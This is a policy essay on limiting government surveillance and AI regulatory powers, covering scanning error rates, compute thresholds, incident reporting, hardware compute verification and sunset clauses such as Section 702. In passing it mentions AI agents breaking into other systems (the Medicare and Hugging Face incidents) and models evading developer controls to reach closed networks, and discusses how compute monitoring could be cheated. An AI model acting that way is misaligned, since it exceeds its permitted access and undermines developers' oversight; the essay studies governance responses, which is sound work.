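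The error rates in the report also measure different things. Google's reviewers rejected 0.54% of the items its system had matched to known abuse images in 2024. Meta reported 0.12%, but it counted only decisions it reversed after an appeal, which would leave out anyone who was wrongly flagged and did not appeal. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, looked for new abuse images and for grooming, where an adult approaches a child for sex. Its moderators took no action in 13% of the cases flagged as grooming.

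The companies' methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but matching known images seems to be far more accurate than guessing what a conversation means, which supports treating the two separately. In July a proposal to ban scanning for grooming won a majority, 346 votes to 254, but failed because it needed 360. The argument for keeping this scanning is that grooming may involve a child in immediate danger, whereas a known image may be years old. Reports of grooming linked to the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024, although some of the rise may reflect a 2024 US law that made companies report more of it.

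Critics also object to indiscriminate scanning in principle. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against it. The German Bar Association argues that scanning everyone without suspicion is unlawful even when companies do it voluntarily. The association would require a judge's order against a specific suspect. This would protect far more people's privacy but miss abusers whom nobody yet suspects, and better statistics could not settle how to weigh the added privacy against the missed abusers.

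Legislators could at least insist on seeing companies' error figures before making the exemption permanent. A company that failed to report its errors in the standard form could lose the right to scan until it did.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

The nearest equivalent to the Bank Secrecy Act in AI is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required companies that rent out cloud computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports were based on the Biden order that Trump later revoked.

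A government has good reason to know who is renting enough computing power to train a dangerous model. But a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, just as Anthropic had to shut out everyone when it could not verify nationality. For a similar reason, banks have gone further than the cash rule requires. One large bank told GAO that it records who is making a transaction once the amount reaches $500, in case that person's transactions later add up to more than $10,000.

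The comparison fits best if the rule covers every account. If it covers only customers who rent thousands of advanced chips for weeks at a time, officials may have few enough customers to look into each one. A drafter should therefore limit the checks to those customers and schedule a review of the threshold, since computing costs change much faster than consumer prices. Cloud companies should also be free to stop collecting any detail that investigators do not use.

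### AI incident reports

Incident reporting is much less like the cash reports, because only a few companies develop frontier models. Suppose 20 developers each file 100 reports a year and an official spends four hours on each one. That would take 8,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for four or five people. Spending one minute on each of 2025's cash reports would take nearly 200 people.

Firms may report too much or too little, depending on whom the report is about. A bank files too many reports because they concern someone else, and an AI company that refers chatbot users to the police is tempted to do the same. A developer that reports an incident is describing its own failure, so it may stay silent or report late, as OpenAI did in Australia. For incident reporting, penalties for silence and legal protection for honest reports are more useful than exemptions.

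That could change if legislators extended the duty from frontier developers to every business that uses AI agents. The Bank Secrecy Act spread from banks to casinos in much the same way. Thousands of firms would then have a reason to report every minor malfunction, and serious incidents would be harder to find. To prevent this, the law could define a reportable incident by the harm it caused or nearly caused, and require a vote before anyone extended the duty to new kinds of firm.

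It could also make the agency publish, for each type of report, how many it received, how many its staff read, and how many led to a warning, a repair or an investigation. If a type of report had led to none of these after three years, the duty to file it would end on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. The number of reports read would be a poor trigger for repeal, because an agency could keep a useless duty in force by opening more files. Auditors could instead pick closed cases at random and ask investigators which reports had helped.

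A duty to report catastrophes needs a different rule. If no developer reports a catastrophe for three years, that may only mean that none has happened, and keeping the duty in force is very little burden.

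## Limiting what a power covers and what data it collects

Cash reports multiplied because the dollar threshold for filing them stayed fixed while prices rose. Many AI laws set a fixed threshold with the same weakness, measured in computing operations. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A drafter who wants a narrow power has to choose a trigger that will stay narrow over time, and limit how much information officials receive and what they may do with it.

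### What triggers the duty

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act; above 10²⁶ in SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act | Developers can estimate it before training starts | Drifts away from what models can do |
| Measured capability | The classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 | Aims at the danger itself | Rewards developers for not testing |
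| Developer's size | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties in SB 53 | Anyone can check it against accounts | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
| Harmful use | Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that did not pass | Leaves research alone | Reaches a huge number of businesses |

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, gives the usual argument for counting the operations used in training, which is that developers have gained new capabilities through ever larger training runs, and many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dangerous in the wrong hands. A compute trigger can also take effect early. SB 53 covers companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a developer can have duties before it has anything to sell.

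Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law triggered by a model's capabilities would give developers a reason not to test for them. If a company never tests its model for hacking ability, it has no result that would bring the model under the law. Capabilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the worst ones may appear.

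Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model. American law treats banks in much the same way, because their products change too quickly for a separate rule on each. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Companies of that size change less often than models do, and legislators can follow the changes without understanding machine learning. However, the clause would not cover a small company that copies a large one's methods.

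Use rules can reach far, though they appeal to people who, like Howard, want to leave development alone. The Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. Enforcing such a rule also requires information about what thousands of businesses do with AI, rather than about the few companies covered by a development rule. Howard's alternative, liability after the harm, requires no such reports, but it would not give a government notice of a break-in like the one in Australia.

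A law stays narrow if it covers only developers that meet all of its triggers. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. For a duty to report incidents, size alone is probably a sufficient trigger.

### Why compute thresholds age

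Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed that the best models needed far more computing than the legal thresholds. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

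The cause is better algorithms, which let developers match a model's capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months and the same fall takes nearly four and a half years. At either rate, the legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold.

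Meanwhile, more developers can afford to cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold, which would cover only about 15 models a year: those trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. But officials would need to know the size of that run, which companies usually keep secret, and a dangerous model would no longer be covered once somebody trained another with more than ten times the compute.

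How to count the computing used to train a model is also uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate training data, or to repeat a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training might never end. Two states could count differently, so that one state's law covers a model and the other's does not. Companies could also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and inspectors would then have to audit their calculations. A possible alternative is training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested for voluntary limits. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

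Each of these difficulties gives legislators a reason to widen the law. Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. David Sacks objects that this is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first objection, because models that advanced the frontier were much closer to the proposed threshold than a factor of 100. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. Sacks's "eventually" is fair, though,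 because Anthropic's framework exempts small start-ups today, but $500 million in revenue may be unremarkable for an AI company in ten years.

The duties attached to a definition can also grow. Anthropic first supported disclosure laws and later wanted the government to have the power to block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) attributes this change partly to the dangers revealed by the company's Mythos Preview model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support a new California bill that would cap the share of its computing that a very large developer may spend on frontier research. The bill's definition combines the familiar thresholds of $1 billion and 10²⁵. Amodei's reasons may be good, but a legislator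 who accepts a definition for a light reporting duty should expect someone to propose using it for a heavier one.

Who can change a law's scope matters as much as the scope it starts with. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust some definitions by regulation. Legislators removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links this safeguard to the risk of "scope creep". EU officials have more freedom and can designate models below the EU's threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A reasonable compromise would let an agency narrow the law by itself but require a vote to widen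 it.

### What officials may do with the information

A narrow trigger offers little protection if officials can use the data they collect for any purpose. Government lawyers stretched the word "relevant" in section 215 because Congress had left it undefined. A closed list of harms is harder to stretch. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic's draft federal bill would go further by letting the government block a model only over an imminent risk on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

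Those figures suit a power to ban a model, but they are much too high for a duty to report an incident. The Medicare breach did nowhere near $1 billion of damage, and a government that waited for losses on that scale would learn nothing from smaller incidents. A law should therefore set a high threshold for banning a model and a lower one for requiring a report. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among its risks. These can be serious, but officials have more room to interpret them, so a law that includes them should not make them grounds for a ban.

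The law also has to prevent function creep by forbidding any use beyond the stated purpose, because a promise is not enough. Singapore's ministers, for example, had said they would use data from the Covid contact-tracing system only to trace infections. In January 2021, after most residents had joined, the government admitted that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes. Germany had already passed a stricter law for its motorway lorry toll, which prohibited anyone from using or seizing the toll records under any other law. The police could not get the records even for a murder case, which is a real drawback, but the rule let lorry drivers know what the records were for.

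An exception can undo such a ban. American law protects tax records but allows disclosure for some criminal investigations, and in April 2025 the tax agency relied on that exception when it agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. Rules that make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers would create a list that other agencies would want just as much. A drafter should name immigration enforcement and general policing as forbidden uses, keep the records in a separate system that immigration officials and police cannot search, and bar from court any evidence that officials obtained by breaking the rule. If someone's life were in immediate danger, the agency could warn the police first and ask a judge to approve the disclosure within a day.

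The ban should cover companies' information too. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably fear that an honest safety report would count against it in the next contract.

### Collecting less and deleting it

Records are safest when the government never receives them. For most incidents, officials need to know what the model did and which systems it reached, but not who was using it or what they wrote. A cloud company could confirm to officials that it has checked a large customer's identity but keep the passport scan, so officials would need a court order to see it.

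Deletion rules are harder to get right. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records of its agents' activity, and a rule requiring their deletion after a month might have prevented it from ever finding the breach. But the records that mattered described the actions of an agent working for OpenAI itself, so a law could make developers keep their own agents' action logs for a year, with personal details removed, and delete customers' conversations much sooner. To guard against tampering, the developer could send the agency a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each log. The agency could not read the log from its hash, but if the developer later changed even one character of the log, the two would no longer match.

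Outside evaluators offer another way to check a company without publishing its secrets. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether important findings depended on it. Readers still had to trust METR about the redacted evidence, but they knew how much the findings relied on it.

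### Checking computers without reading their contents

Governments that do not trust a company, or each other, may want proof from the hardware. Yo Shavit, whom Howard quoted on policing personal computers, proposed a method in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It covers only specialised chips in large data centres:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the model weights in its memory. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
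2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their hashes.
4. The developer shows that a declared training run produced those weights, and repeats parts of the run on computers that both sides trust.
5. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

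Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden run occupies a share *f* of a developer's chips, and each of those chips holds a hash that the developer cannot explain, a sample of *n* chips will catch the run with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose the developer owns a million Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would occupy about 32,000 chips, and inspectors would need to sample about 92 for a 95% chance of catching it. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would occupy about 3,200 chips, and inspectors would need to sample about 935 for the same chance.

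That is still practical, but hiding 3,200 chips from the register is much easier than hiding 32,000. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably exceeded 10²⁶, and guessed that matching Fable 5 would still take about that much even with the latest efficiency gains. If he is right, monitoring can work for now, but each further gain in efficiency makes it harder.

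Newer work also looks at what a whole data centre is doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing, in hours of chip time, and label it as research, customer service, safety monitoring and so on. Auditors would check the log, and the public would see only totals, such as 20% for research that improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Their example log contains no conversations but has a column for the user behind each task. Auditors rarely need that column to check a rule about totals, and given the history of American phone records, a drafter should leave it out of anything the government can copy.

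Two other methods could reveal even less. Secure hardware can run a program in a sealed part of a chip and sign a statement about which program it ran, using a key that the manufacturer installed. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a claim is true, for example that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | How ready it is |
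|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company logs | How much computing went to each kind of work | Prompts and model weights | Usable now if companies cooperate |
| Hashes of weights | Whether declared runs explain the sampled chips | Most weights and data, except in the parts that inspectors repeat | Needs new chip firmware and a chip register |
| Secure hardware | Which software a chip ran | Weights, data and prompts | Partly available, but attackers have broken it |
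| Zero-knowledge proofs | That one stated claim is true | Everything else | Far too slow for frontier training |

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure Intel and AMD servers. With those keys, they could forge the servers' statements about what they are running. The attack needs physical access, which a cheating data-centre owner has. For zero-knowledge proofs, researchers in 2024 needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a network with 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. Neither secure servers nor zero-knowledge proofs can show that a company has no other chips elsewhere, or that a model is safe.

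Critics can object that a verification device is lasting infrastructure. Once every advanced chip can transmit information about its owner, a later government could collect more data, or switch off the chips of a company it dislikes, just by changing the software. In their survey *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues are hopeful about verification but warn that it needs protection against abuse and the concentration of power. They also found that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

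Supporters can reply that engineers can build limits into a device more firmly than legislators can write them into a law. A device could be able to send only a few permitted numbers, use published designs, and accept new software only if both the government and an independent body sign it. Baker and colleagues describe monitoring equipment that sits beside the chips, which people could unplug when an agreement ended. This argument is good for separate equipment but weaker for features inside the chip, which would remain after the law ended. Someone would also have to keep the power to change those features to make security repairs.

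Rival countries may have no better way to check each other than such devices. But a government that regulates a company on its own territory can already use audits, whistleblowers and court orders, so a hardware mandate for an ordinary reporting law would fail the third question of the proportionality test.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Here is an invented clause of the kind that often appears in early drafts:

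> Developers of advanced AI shall promptly give the Authority any information relevant to AI safety, including information about users. The Authority may use and share this information as it considers necessary to protect the public.

A narrower version could read:

> 1. A covered developer must notify the Incident Office within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred.
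> 2. A covered developer is a company that, together with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion in the last calendar year on developing general-purpose AI models. The Office must adjust this figure for inflation every year.
> 3. A reportable incident occurs when a model that the developer trains, tests or operates (a) enters another person's computer system without permission, (b) evades the developer's controls and reaches a network that the developer had closed to it, or (c) substantially helps someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
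> 4. The notice must state what the model did, when, which systems it affected and what the developer is doing about it. It must not include users' names, messages or account details.
> 5. The Office may use the notice only to investigate the incident, warn those at risk and prevent a recurrence. No public body may use it for immigration, tax or procurement decisions, or to investigate users. The Office may warn the police of an immediate danger to life, but must ask a judge within 24 hours to approve the disclosure.
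> 6. The Office must delete the notice after two years unless a judge allows it to keep the notice for an open case.
> 7. Only the legislature may lower the figure in paragraph 2, add to the list in paragraph 3 or permit further uses.

The deadline changes from "promptly" to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened, which would have ruled out the 29 days OpenAI spent preparing an email. A spending figure replaces "advanced AI" because it does not go out of date when algorithms improve, and adjusting it for inflation avoids the mistake in the cash-reporting rule. A closed list replaces "relevant to AI safety". The list covers the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, even though the models were unreleased, and excludes chatbots that only offend a minister. It sets no minimum damage, because the purpose is to learn from incidents before they become disasters.

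Paragraph 4 removes users, whom the original clause included without giving a reason. Paragraph 5 replaces the Authority's view of what is "necessary" with a list of uses that a court can interpret. The two-year limit gives investigators time to compare incidents but prevents the Office from building a permanent archive. The last paragraph requires whoever wants more to make the case for it.

The narrow clause would leave gaps. A company that spent $900 million could stay silent about a break-in, and so could a criminal group running a model it had downloaded. Investigators trying to identify a user who had asked for help with a weapon would have to go to court for the name, which might delay them by a day. A sponsor who thinks one of these gaps is too dangerous can propose closing it, and legislators can then ask what evidence supports that addition.

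## Writing an expiry date that ends the power

Even the narrow version of that clause would stay in force until a legislature repealed it. A drafter could make it expire after five years, but a power can continue after its expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages without a separate court order for each person, expired on 12 June 2026, but the agencies were still collecting messages under it in December.

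### What a sunset clause can end

The simplest sunset clause ends only the statute. Officials can no longer start anything new under it, but their existing orders may stay in force, and they may keep the data they have collected. A fuller clause also ends the orders and requires officials to delete the data. Britain destroyed the data when it scrapped its most recent identity card scheme in 2010. The repealing Act gave the government two months to destroy the register, and a minister helped to shred the hard drives. Many American states apply sunset clauses to agencies, which close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them.

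An expiry date doesn't end a power if officials can do the same thing under another law. America's main export control statute lapsed in August 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force until Congress passed a new Act in 2018. Officials probably used that Act against Fable 5.

### What research finds about renewal

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators know little about a new danger, and a law that expires lets them act immediately and decide again once they know more. An expiry date also means that supporters must find a majority to keep the law, rather than opponents having to find one to repeal it.

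That argument depends on legislators taking the second decision seriously. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams examined whether they do in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), and were mostly disappointed. In 2003 Australia let its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, detain people for questioning for up to a week, even if they were not suspects. The power was due to expire after three years. A parliamentary committee reviewed it and recommended extending it for about five years, but the government chose ten. ASIO never used its power to detain, yet Parliament kept extending it until 2020. Australia's control orders, which restrict people whom no court has convicted, had a ten-year limit from the start, longer than three full parliamentary terms.

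American states have had somewhat more success with agencies. Colorado passed the first sunset law of this kind in 1976 and most other states soon copied it, though several later gave up because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas kept going, and its legislature reviews each agency about every 12 years, with a permanent staff who publish their findings before the vote. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and merged a similar number, many of them minor. Most agencies survive with changes, so even a well-run sunset review is more likely to reform what it reviews than to end it.

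### Eighteen years of Section 702

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to give a legal basis to parts of a secret programme that President George W. Bush had started. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' data and search what they collect.
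2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court may approve it for up to a year.
3. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and direct companies, such as email providers, to hand over the messages.

The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some targets write to Americans, whose messages end up in the same database. The FBI can search it for an American's name without a warrant, and members of both parties have tried to change that for almost two decades.

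Congress set a new expiry date every time it renewed the section. Leaving out short extensions, the votes were:

| | House | Senate | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 (first passed) | 293–129 (69%) | 69–28 (71%) | End of 2012 |
| 2012 | 301–118 (72%) | 73–23 (76%) | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | 256–164 (61%) | 65–34 (66%) | End of 2023 |
| April 2024 | 273–147 (65%) | 60–34 (64%) | April 2026 |

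The deadlines did produce changes, some narrowing the power and others widening it. The 2024 renewal banned agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). But it added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and let the government demand help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment. In testimony to Congress, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, said the provision on service providers covered a "dizzying range" of organisations (Goitein, 2026). An amendment to require warrants failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

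In 2026 the renewals stopped:

- On 17 April, five-year and 18-month renewals failed in the House. Congress extended the deadline by ten days, as McDaniel (2026), in *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, reported.
- On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms. It had no chance in the Senate, because Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).
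- On 30 April Congress extended the deadline again, to 12 June. The House vote was 261–111.
- On 11 June the House rejected an extension to 2 July by 218 votes to 198, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

The last vote was only partly about surveillance. Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official known for pursuing the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who strongly supported Section 702 refused to extend it while he was the choice. Before Trump chose Pulte, negotiators had seemed to be moving towards a three-year deal without a warrant rule, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The expiry date gave Congress a chance to refuse an extension, but Congress used it only because of an unpopular appointment.

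### Why the collection continued

Under the 2008 law's transition clause, any order or directive in force when the section expires "shall continue in effect" until its own end date. The court had approved a one-year certification in March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 and can add new targets under the same certification.

Some members of Congress doubted that companies would comply. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, warned that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service found that the transition clause preserves that protection too. The surveillance court had already held in 2008 that a directive to Yahoo remained binding after the law behind it had expired. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

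The lapse also did not remove any data. Crawford told the House that the database "would remain available to search", according to the Congressional Record (2026). He worried that it would gradually go out of date.

A transition clause has a reasonable purpose, because few legislators want to switch off a large intelligence programme overnight. It may even have helped opponents of Section 702, who could vote against an extension in June without ending collection that week. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argued in August that the lapse had given Congress time to write reforms without a deadline pushing it to renew the law unchanged. But a year is far longer than an orderly shutdown needs, and it greatly extends every renewal.

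### How six months becomes eighteen

Let *E* be the time until a law expires and *C* the longest life of an order made under it. If orders outlive the law, officials can use the power for up to *E* + *C*. Under Section 702, *C* is 12 months. The table assumes that Congress passes an extension in mid-December 2026, and that the court approves a new one-year certification just before the extension runs out:

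| Extension | Law expires | Collection can continue until | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Already expired | 17 March 2027 | 3 months |
| One month | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-January 2028 | 13 months |
| Six months | Mid-June 2027 | Mid-June 2028 | 18 months |
| One year | Mid-December 2027 | Mid-December 2028 | 24 months |

In *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (James Ball, 2026), Goitein made the same calculation and concluded that even a short extension would effectively last the rest of Trump's term. That is almost exactly right for the one-year extension, since the term ends in January 2029. A six-month extension would end about seven months before the term does.

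In December 2023 Congress used the annual defence bill to extend the section by less than four months, to 19 April 2024. Early that April the court approved a new certification, so collection could have continued until April 2025 even if Congress had refused a longer renewal.

Supporters of Section 702 want to use the defence bill again. Congress nearly always passes it, and few members would vote against the whole bill to stop one part. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal before the newly elected Congress meets in January, because afterwards "it's going to be a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). In early December, 46 House members from both parties opposed the plan and wanted a separate vote in which Congress could consider reforms (Common Dreams, *Lawmakers Warn Against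 Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills*, 2026). Thirty-one incoming Democrats also objected (Common Dreams, *Incoming House Democrats Oppose Lame-Duck Extension of Spying Powers*, 2026). On 9 December James Ball reported that Republican leaders might combine the defence bill with government funding and farm legislation, which would make a renewal even harder to stop.

### The same words with more reach

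Goitein also argues that AI can enlarge a power even if Congress renews it word for word. The existing safeguards apply when an official searches the database for a particular American, for example by name or email address. An AI model could analyse the whole database without anyone typing in a name. The administration could then argue that it had not searched for any American, even though the model had analysed the messages of every American in the database.

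Staff shortages used to make this impractical. Suppose the database holds a billion messages of 300 tokens each. At one message a minute, about 9,000 people would need a year to read them all. At the price Patel used for camera footage, $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read them for about $30,000.

Goitein describes an argument that the administration could make, which is weaker evidence than an argument it has made. But government lawyers have already stretched "relevant" to cover nearly every phone call, so leaving the gap open would be careless. Congress could close it by defining a search as any analysis, by a person or a machine, that picks out information about an American. A sunset review should therefore examine what officials can now do with a power, as well as whether they have followed the rules.

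### The government's case for renewal

More than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, according to a government figure that McDaniel reported. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that officials also credit Section 702 with disrupting terrorist plots, tracing ransomware attacks and helping to locate the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, who was killed in a 2022 US drone strike. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, did not think the June lapse was a "horrific risk", but called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily avoid.

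The risk will be larger after March. Agencies would then generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target works for a foreign power or terrorist group. The court normally approves a few hundred such orders a year, so it could not handle 350,000, and many targets would not meet the standard. This is a strong argument for having some version of the programme.

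It is a weaker argument for renewing the programme unchanged. A warrant rule for searches about Americans would leave the collection of foreigners' messages alone, and most of the examples that officials give concern foreigners. Officials also have a separate argument against warrants. CSIS's *Section 702* compares a search to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which needs no further permission because the government already holds the information lawfully. Officials add that warrants would slow down urgent investigations. An emergency exception would answer part of that objection, but an analyst following a weak lead often could not show probable cause, and so could not run the search at all.

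### Designs that make the date matter

The most direct fix is to end every order on the day the law expires, even if the order carries a later date. Where a sudden stop would be dangerous, the law could allow 60 days to wind down existing orders but forbid new targets in that time. This reduces *C* in the formula from 12 months to at most two. The law should also require officials to delete the data, except records a judge has approved for a particular case. Otherwise the agency could no longer collect data but could still search the old records for years.

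A second safeguard is a separate vote on renewal. *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026), written for EFF, argues for one. Congress cannot firmly bind itself to a rule requiring separate votes, since a later law can override an earlier one and each chamber can waive its own rules. But supporters of a power would at least have to waive the rule openly. Many state constitutions, including California's, already limit each bill to a single subject, and France's Constitutional Council used a comparable rule against the extension of the camera trial. Unrelated disputes can still decide a separate vote, as they did in the June vote on Section 702.

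Legislators also need the evidence before they vote. The surveillance court's March 2026 order was still secret when Congress debated renewal in April and June, although the Intelligence Committee's senior senators from both parties had asked the government to publish it. A law could require a public review six months before the expiry date and end the power early if the review does not appear. Without such a penalty, officials can let the review deadline pass, as the US Treasury did with its review of the cash-reporting threshold. However, early expiry should not be the penalty for a rule that protects the public, because an administration that disliked the rule could end it by not publishing the review.

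Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a tougher design in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A simple majority of the legislature could approve emergency powers for about two months. Renewing them for another two months would take 60% of the votes, the next renewal 70%, and every renewal after that 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which later extensions of a state of emergency need 60%.

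Ackerman designed this rising threshold for short emergencies, but the votes on Section 702 show how it might affect a longer power. The 2012 renewal would have cleared 60% in both chambers. The 2018 renewal would have needed 70%, but it received 61% in the House and 66% in the Senate. With those votes, the section would have ended more than eight years before it did. More likely, its supporters would have offered a warrant rule to win the missing votes, and encouraging such concessions is a large part of the design's appeal.

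Requiring a larger majority for each renewal does little to end a power that almost nobody in the legislature opposes. France's first extension of its state of emergency received 99% of the votes cast, and British MPs renewed the Coronavirus Act in March 2021 with 86%. The requirement also gives a small group a veto, since at an 80% threshold just over a fifth of legislators can end a power that everybody else considers necessary.

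### The costs of an expiry date

A law with an expiry date can lapse by accident. In July 2023, rules requiring about 3,200 high-risk American chemical sites to guard against terrorists expired. The House had voted 409–1 to extend them, but Rand Paul, one of the senators who had helped to end section 215, blocked quick passage in the Senate. Two years later, Congress had still not restored them.

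Frequent deadlines make such accidents more likely. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing over an unrelated dispute, a law that needs renewing every two years has a 41% chance of lapsing at least once in ten years (1 − 0.9⁵). With renewals every five years, the chance is 19% (1 − 0.9²).

Deadlines also give people something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would keep the state's medical board open, to force a special session on other issues, including which toilets transgender people could use. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks let politicians seek contributions from the same companies before every renewal. A company that expects a rule to lapse may also put off hiring the staff it needs to comply, especially if it is lobbying against renewal.

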